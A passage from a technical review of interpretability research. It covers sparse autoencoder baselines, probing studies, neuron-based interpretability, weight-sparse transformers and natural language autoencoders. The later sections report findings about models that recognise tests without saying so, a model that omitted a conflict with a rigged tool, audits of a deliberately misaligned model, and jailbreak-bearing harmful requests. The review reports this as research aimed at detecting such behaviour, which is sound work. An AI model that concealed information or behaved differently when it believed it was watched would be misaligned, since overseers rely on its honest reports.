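| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A language model could also describe the soft-frozen latents almost as well as the trained ones. Its descriptions could be used to predict whether a text would activate a latent, with 88% accuracy for the soft-frozen latents and 90% for the fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard tests cannot show that an SAE has found meaningful features, because random baselines match trained SAEs on them. They present this as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment of SAEs.

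"Match" slightly overstates the result, because the headline comparison uses the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline did as well as full training on every test. Korznikov and colleagues also made 30 comparisons across two models and three layers, with three training runs each. The fully trained dictionary was significantly better on variance explained in all 30, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20.

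On the editing test, an edit that changed nothing would score 0.5, the average of 0 for altering the chosen fact and 1 for preserving the others. The frozen decoder scored 0.55, which is barely better. At the other two layers, even fully trained dictionaries scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the test could hardly distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones.

The soft-frozen decoder did best at editing, but its directions are less random than they sound. If $r$ is a latent's random starting direction and $f$ is a feature perpendicular to it, the latent may move to

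$$d=0.8\,r+0.6\,f$$

A soft-frozen latent must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, but training can still bring it to a similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that direction. Without training, even the closest of 73,728 random directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.1 with the feature. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen latent has almost no chance of pointing directly at a given feature, but training can still partly align it with one. When they raised the required similarity from 0.8 to 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68. At 0.95, a latent can have a similarity of at most about 0.31 with a perpendicular feature, which is still well above chance.

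Freezing the decoder also leaves the encoder free to learn when each latent should be active, which is all the description and probing tests depend on. These two baselines therefore show that a latent can be easy to describe even if its direction is wrong. The frozen encoder is a better test of whether latents are interpretable without learning. About 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, which is a lot for random directions but much worse than full training, where the average score was 0.90. Most of the interpretability therefore seems to come from training.

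Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary SAEs also stay close to their random starting points. In one training run, the SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of training, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its directions had hardly moved. This is more evidence that low error can come before good latents. But the latents in a finished dictionary cannot all have stayed close to their starting points. If two soft-frozen latents from different random seeds each moved as far as allowed towards the same feature, their similarity would typically be only 0.36. Paulo and Belrose found that 42% of latents in two Pythia dictionaries matched at a threshold of 0.7, so those latents must have moved much further.

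### How many planted features the dictionaries found

Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. They gave each SAE the right number of latents and the right L0. When all the features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them. BatchTopK found only three features, and JumpReLU and nested dictionaries also found almost none, even though all three designs explained about 67% of the variance.

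When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features while the others found 7–9%, mainly the most common ones. Variance explained therefore did not reflect the roughly fivefold difference in the number of features found.

The percentages are low partly because most of the features were rare. In this artificial data, the most common 7–9% of features account for roughly 50–59% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. A dictionary can therefore miss most of the features and still represent most of what appears in a typical activation, as in Peng and colleagues' theory, where dictionaries learn common features first.

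The test also has few dimensions for its number of features. By the compressed-sensing formula, recovering 20 active features out of 3,200 takes about $20\ln(160)\approx 101$ dimensions times a constant, and there were only 100. Even a solver that knew the true directions might often fail to find the right code. Still, TopK's near-perfect result with equally common features shows that the data were enough to identify the directions, so the other designs failed at a possible task.

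TopK's advantage held on SynthSAEBench, the benchmark with correlated features, but not on Gemma, where its frozen versions were again competitive with the trained one. On SynthSAEBench, raising the number of active latents from 20 to 100 brought all four designs closer to the true features.

### Probing with scarce, noisy or shifted data

If latents match the concepts a model uses, they should make those concepts easier to detect, especially with few labelled examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a sentence is grammatical. They used activations from Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

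For each task, they trained a simple classifier on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared these SAE probes with five methods that use the activations directly, including logistic regression, the usual linear probe. To avoid choosing a method after seeing the test results, they always selected the one that did best on validation data, and measured whether adding SAE probes to the options improved results on separate test data.

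With plenty of balanced data, a researcher who had the option of using SAE probes would choose one on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would fall slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then reduced the training data to as few as two examples and varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Neither change gave SAE probes a meaningful average advantage. They also compared one SAE probe with logistic regression when up to half of the training labels were wrong, and the SAE probe was no better.

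Kantamneni and colleagues also compared Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million latents and found that size mattered relatively little, while a higher L0 gave better probes. Results on OpenAI's 61 labelled tasks had improved with dictionary size, but each classifier there used only one latent. A classifier that can combine up to 128 latents may not need a single latent that fits the concept.

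SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on the French translation, because it was inactive on the French phrase. Nobody would have predicted this from the description "mentions of living rooms". Removing latents that seemed irrelevant improved results on some tasks, but the gains were much smaller than the losses from the change in data.

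An earlier Anthropic experiment found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one biology dataset. Its probes used each latent's highest activation across the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. When they switched to Anthropic's method on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once they added a baseline that learns which tokens to use, which suggests that much of the apparent advantage had come from using more of the text.

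In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni and Engels call these results substantially more negative than the ones they first posted. They add that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to how useful an SAE is in practice.

One latent from the million-latent dictionary did prove useful. It seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, including some that a standard dataset labelled as grammatical. The combined votes of three language models differed from the dataset's labels on 25% of 1,000 sentences. The latent was more accurate than logistic regression on the sentences with wrong labels, but logistic regression could also have led the researchers to suspect the labels.

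### Harmful requests and Google DeepMind's decision

Smith and colleagues tried a task with more practical importance, detecting harmful intent in users' requests, with a version of Gemma 2 9B trained for conversation. Many of the harmful requests came with a jailbreak, extra text meant to get past a model's refusals. The final test used jailbreaks and sources of requests that were not in the training data. Smith and colleagues expected a few good latents to do better than a linear probe on this test, because the probe could rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

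The linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the new kinds of request. The best single latent did much worse and could not fit even the training data. About 20 latents could fit it, but they did distinctly worse on the new requests. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

Some of the information was missing from the reconstruction. A linear probe on the reconstruction scored 0.002 lower than one on the original activations when the requests were like those in training, but 0.048 lower on the new ones. A dictionary that seems to preserve a concept in one test can therefore lose part of it in another.

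Smith and colleagues then gave fundamental research on SAEs lower priority because of known problems such as absorption and several failures, including other groups' results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. They did not call SAEs useless, and one had helped them find a flaw in their own data. A latent for question marks showed them that only the harmless examples contained questions. Fixing this before the comparison also made the linear probe more reliable. They did not report whether a larger dictionary would have done better.

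These results do not show that Gemma lacks a feature for harmful intent, or that the dictionary missed it. The concept might be a mixture of many features, which a linear probe can combine but a few latents cannot capture. Gemma's version of the concept might also differ slightly from the one in the labels. A commenter on the post argued that interpretability researchers should care more about the model's version, and suggested testing whether latents predict the model's behavior, such as refusing a request.

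The interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even a perfect dictionary might not give better probes. In his view, the experiment mainly tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few understandable concepts, and they might not, however good the dictionary is. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that he would have accepted a small gap, but such a large one suggested that the SAE had not found the right concepts. Both could be right, since the failure is evidence against using these latents as detectors but weaker evidence about which features Gemma has.

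### Discovering concepts instead of detecting them

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the negative results mostly concern the wrong kind of task. In probing and steering, the researcher starts with a named concept and can collect examples of it, so simpler methods have an advantage. An SAE probe also has no information beyond what is in the activations. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark of 500 concepts, for example, four simpler methods detected concepts better than an SAE did, and prompting and fine-tuning were better at steering.

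In discovery, the researcher starts without a named concept. They might want to know what makes people click on a headline, and an SAE provides a list of candidate concepts to test. The answer may be a familiar concept, such as surprise, that they had not thought to check. Peng, Movva and colleagues give two main examples. One is a method that uses latents to find concepts that predict engagement with headlines or the party of a speaker in Congress. Some of these latents represent protest and criticism of Congress's inaction. The other is Lindsey and colleagues' study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku plans poems and adds numbers.

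This explains why the same tool could fail at one task and be useful for another, but the division between them is not sharp. Peng, Movva and colleagues acknowledge a growing number of positive results with known concepts. Researchers can also make discoveries with simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues, for instance, used logistic regression to find the same punctuation flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing that they had first found with an SAE. In an exercise Marks mentions, searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to an SAE for finding a model's hidden objective. To show that dictionaries are especially good at discovery, researchers would have to compare them with such methods on questions whose answers they do not know in advance.

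Work from 2026 tests this only indirectly. In Peng and colleagues' later experiments on embedding models, the largest dictionaries had the best latents for known categories such as countries and species. This suggests that larger dictionaries would offer more candidates for discovery, but the experiments did not measure whether people learned more from them. Korznikov and colleagues found latents for kindness, deadlines and measurements in baseline SAEs that were partly random. A dictionary may therefore be a source of good hypotheses about text even if its latents don't match the model's own directions.

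This hardly matters for a question about headlines, because researchers can check the hypothesis on new headlines. A hypothesis about the model needs different evidence. Shi and colleagues point out that a network might not use a feature even if people can describe it well. A successful probe shows little more than that the information is present. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to change the feature and measure how the model's behaviour changes.

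## Reading a model without a large sparse dictionary

A sparse autoencoder is a second model, and several of its problems, such as absorption and disagreement between random seeds, may come from it rather than from the model under study. Some researchers have tried to do without one. The interpretability company Goodfire reads a model's own neurons, OpenAI trained new models with very few connections, and Anthropic trained language models to describe activations in words.

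### Neurons as a ready-made dictionary

Each neuron has a fixed output vector. The model multiplies this vector by the neuron's activation and adds the result to the residual stream, much as an SAE's decoder does with a latent's direction. A model's neurons are therefore a dictionary that needs no additional training.

In many recent models, a neuron takes two readings of its input $x$, along weight vectors $g$ and $u$, and multiplies them after passing the first through SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. When the first reading is large, SiLU barely changes it, so the activation is approximately

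$$a\approx(g\cdot x)(u\cdot x)=\tfrac14\Big[\big((u+g)\cdot x\big)^2-\big((u-g)\cdot x\big)^2\Big]$$

A strongly positive activation depends mainly on the direction $u+g$, and a strongly negative one on $u-g$. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) therefore treats each neuron as two features. Goodfire calls the two signs the neuron's poles.

Interest in neurons revived when Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE latents. Goodfire's Nick Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), arguing that researchers, himself included, had misread the early evidence for superposition.

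Part of that evidence was the Inception v1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Another example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, apparently to be stored there for later use. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, now says no later neuron reads that combination.

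He also retrained Inception v1 with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. In the new model, 99–100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. When he varied the model's size 300-fold, small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while large ones had separate neurons for specific cars. This resembles feature splitting, but it happened in the network itself, so splitting isn't necessarily an artifact of the SAE's training loss.

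Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect related patterns one step at a time. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. He warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job.

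### Strong activations, modes and descriptions

The measurements behind this view come mainly from Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small blocks of neurons called experts. They set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. The critical activations, which have most of the effect on later layers, lie above a neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

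One method for finding out what a neuron does traces which earlier neurons drive its activation and which later neurons use its output, then groups similar traces into clusters called modes. A neuron that responds to two topics can therefore count as having one role if the same earlier and later neurons are involved for both. Most neurons have a single mode or one that far outweighs the others. For example, one neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rare second mode for tornadoes.

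AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- **Detection:** a judge model used the description to predict whether a passage activates the neuron, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation:** the judge predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of the real activations repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, as a share of the most that could be repaired.
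- **Synthesis:** a model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

A high detection score is the easiest to get, because random text rarely shares a topic with the neuron's examples, so even a description that is much too broad could score well, as "stop" did for one of OpenAI's latents. High description scores also need other evidence, since Heap and colleagues got them for SAEs trained on random models. The simulation test is stronger because it depends on the neuron's effect on the model's predictions.

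### Why Anthropic's comparison favoured latents

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found that random latents in Claude 3 Sonnet were easier to describe than random neurons, and that 82% of the latents they sampled had no neuron correlated with them above 0.3. Tigges and colleagues later studied a different model and concentrated on neurons in its experts. Their judge had to simulate only strong activations, whereas Claude 3 Opus, the judge in the 2024 study, had to predict activations on new text in general. Tigges and colleagues also got their descriptions from agents that could run experiments and examine a neuron's connections.

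A neuron can look polysemantic when described by the inputs that activate it but consistent when described by its output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the example of a Llama 3.1 8B neuron that promotes the token "John" both in a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel and in one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. An automated description based on when the neuron activates did not mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at the same time in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

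Shabalin and Piotrowski tested the effect of activation range. On Gemma 3 4B, they compared neurons with the latents of transcoders, which predict a neuron block's output from its input. At the strongest activations, one neuron's examples were about as easy to tell from other neurons' examples as one latent's were from other latents'. When sampling covered the whole range, neurons scored well below latents. Both sides may therefore be right about the activations they examined, and whether neurons are good units depends partly on how much the weaker activations matter.

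### How much of the model the strong neurons cover

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) replied to Goodfire by measuring this in 23 open models. They point out that Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts but didn't prune a shared expert that processes every token. When the shared expert is counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduced this to 12% with the same 2.9% rise in loss.

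Larger models needed more neurons, but these made up a smaller share of the total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 per token to 286,000. The largest model has 62 layers, so it needed an average of about 4,600 neurons per layer for each token. The SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 use 10 to 150 latents per token at a layer, although their reconstructions leave out part of the activation.

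In another Goodfire study, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) used 10 million prompts to find groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that repeatedly influence the same predictions. One group of six neurons makes the model favour words that begin with a vowel when the previous word is "an". Removing the group substantially changed most of these predictions. Keeping only these six neurons and four others that are important on many prompts, and removing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in the same six layers, hardly changed them. Removing any one of the six did almost no damage, so the useful unit here is the group.

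Such groups, limited to 128 neurons each, explained the contribution of at least one layer on only 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. Shilov and colleagues say the unexplained cases may reflect limits of their search as well as computations that do not depend on a few neurons. Even so, describing most neurons individually does not come close to explaining most of the model's predictions.

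Other critics question how far the results will generalise. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model must learn within a prompt, since problematic behaviour often appears on unusual inputs. According to the news report on Cammarata's essay, Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

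### What a dictionary adds to the neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder latents closely copy neurons. They counted a latent as a copy if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same neuron with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. In late layers of the Gemma models, from the smallest to the largest, these latents were a minority of the dictionary (6% to 37%) but accounted for most latent activations (58% to 83%).

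They then trained transcoders of different sizes on Gemma 3 4B and counted the latents that had a strong match under another random seed.

| Latents | Matched under another seed | Matched and similar to a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

When the dictionary was made about 32 times as large, the number of reproducible latents slightly more than doubled, and their share fell from about 30% to 2%. Size may not be the only cause, because larger dictionaries need more training and the number of active latents stayed at 64. Reproducible latents that did not resemble a neuron increased from 2,200 in the smallest dictionary to 11,500 in the largest, so Shabalin and Piotrowski's conclusion that only neuron-like latents recur across seeds is too strong. Those 11,500 latents were rarely active,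 however, and accounted for only about 3% of all latent activations in the largest dictionary.

The dictionary captures some things that single neurons miss. For 1,500 common two-word phrases, the best transcoder latent responded to the phrase itself 76% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. But on a standard set of classification tasks, neurons did at least as well as transcoders for every model tested. After Shabalin and Piotrowski trained one linear map to correct the output, a small set of strong neurons preserved Gemma's predictions better than transcoders did, although it explained less of the variance. Much of the variance that transcoders explain may therefore have little effect on the model's predictions.

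Transcoders and neurons naturally overlap because they describe the same blocks. An SAE on the residual stream serves a different purpose, because the stream also contains attention output and has no neurons of its own. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where compression is more necessary, but not among neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If so, legible neurons would not make residual-stream dictionaries unnecessary.

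In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers but better than a search for keywords or similar text. When used as steering directions, neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

### Training a model with few connections

Goodfire's approach depends on neurons that happened to become interpretable during training, whereas OpenAI tried to make neurons interpretable deliberately. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most weights forced to be exactly zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections.

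Weight sparsity encourages simple arrangements of features. A neuron needs 100 nonzero weights to read a feature exactly if the feature's direction is spread over 100 dimensions of the residual stream, but only one if it lies along a single dimension. When nonzero weights are limited, training should therefore favour giving a feature its own dimension and connecting it only to the neurons that use it. The OpenAI team found that sparser weights also made the residual stream's activations sparser.

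The researchers found the circuit for each simple task by removing as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance on that task. The sparse models' circuits were, on average across tasks, about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss, so the difference wasn't simply due to the sparse models being worse at predicting text. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the model had no working backup elsewhere.

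Later work examined single connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

Sparser weights give smaller circuits but worse predictions at a given model size. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the OpenAI team found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is tiny by current standards.

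The method also explains a new model rather than the one people already use. As a partial remedy, the team trained a sparse model alongside an existing one, with linear maps called bridges that convert between their activations at each layer. They trained for good predictions from any mixture of the two models' layers. The sparse layers can then replace the originals, though two layers can give similar outputs while computing them differently.

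### Translating activations into words

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA) also rebuilds an activation from a simpler code, but the code is a written description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built it from two language models with the same design as the one under study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and predicts the original activation.

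Copies of the original model wrote nonsense at first, because they had never received a middle-layer activation as an input. The team therefore began by training both modules on summaries of the text leading up to each activation, written by Claude Opus 4.5. This alone let the NLA explain about 30–40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer according to

$$r=-\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2$$

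where $h$ is the activation, scaled to length one, $z$ is the description and $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learned at the same time to reduce the same error. Variance explained rose to 60–80%.

The reward does not require descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two modules could in principle develop a private code that works like a lookup table. A penalty for drifting too far from the verbalizer's initial behaviour discourages this. To check for such a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

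### What NLAs found in audits

Anthropic used NLAs while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions repeatedly mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the model switched to it. The team therefore suspected faulty training examples and found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

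In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out the answer before using the tool. The team checked this by tracing the influence of features from a sparse dictionary, and found support for it in a feature for numbers ending in 91 that was active before the tool call.

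NLAs also seem to detect when a model represents a situation as a test but doesn't say so. According to Noqta, a website that reported Anthropic's figures, the descriptions showed this in about 16% of tests involving destructive coding tasks and 26% of prompts from a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. The researchers sampled 50 tokens per transcript and counted the transcript if even one description referred to a test, so the rate below 1% in real conversations means that the method almost never produced such descriptions by accident on ordinary text.

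Tests look different from real conversations, so the verbalizer might detect a test even if the model being studied had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues addressed this by making test scenarios more realistic and by steering the model's activations. Both interventions changed the descriptions in the expected direction.

In a separate exercise, AI agents had to work out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did. According to Noqta, agents with NLAs succeeded 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without them.

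### When a description goes beyond the activation

Bricken and colleagues deliberately gave their SAEs a weak encoder, whereas an NLA's verbalizer is a full language model, so it can add plausible details based on how texts usually go.

The descriptions often contain false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a historical source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. True claims were also more likely to reappear in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. False claims remained common throughout training, even as reconstruction improved, so the reward does little to remove them.

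On average, deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use the reconstructor as a check on a single claim. The researchers could test only claims about the input text, because they could compare those with the text itself but had no such record of what the model was planning or had noticed.

Editing a description and checking whether the model's output changes provides better evidence. Opus was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and the NLA's description included this rhyme before Opus wrote the line. The researchers changed the references from rabbit to mouse, ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to Opus's activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. This shows that the edited part of the description corresponded to something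 Opus used, but it doesn't confirm the other claims in the description.

### Preferences in activations, weights and language

An SAE's training favours explanations with few active latents, so it merges features that often occur together. A weight-sparse model doesn't have this reason to merge features, because it limits the number of connections rather than the number of features present. It favours features that a few weights can compute and read, and might do badly on those that depend on many weak signals. Researchers who use ordinary neurons add no penalty during training, but they introduce a preference afterwards by discarding weak activations.

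An NLA favours concepts that a language model can easily put into words. A rare concept does not need a separate entry, because a description can combine familiar words. For example, it can name any London borough, including those without a dedicated latent in the Sonnet dictionaries. But a feature with no ordinary name, or a precise position along a curve, may be hard to express in a few paragraphs. An SAE could have a latent for such a feature before anyone had a name for it.
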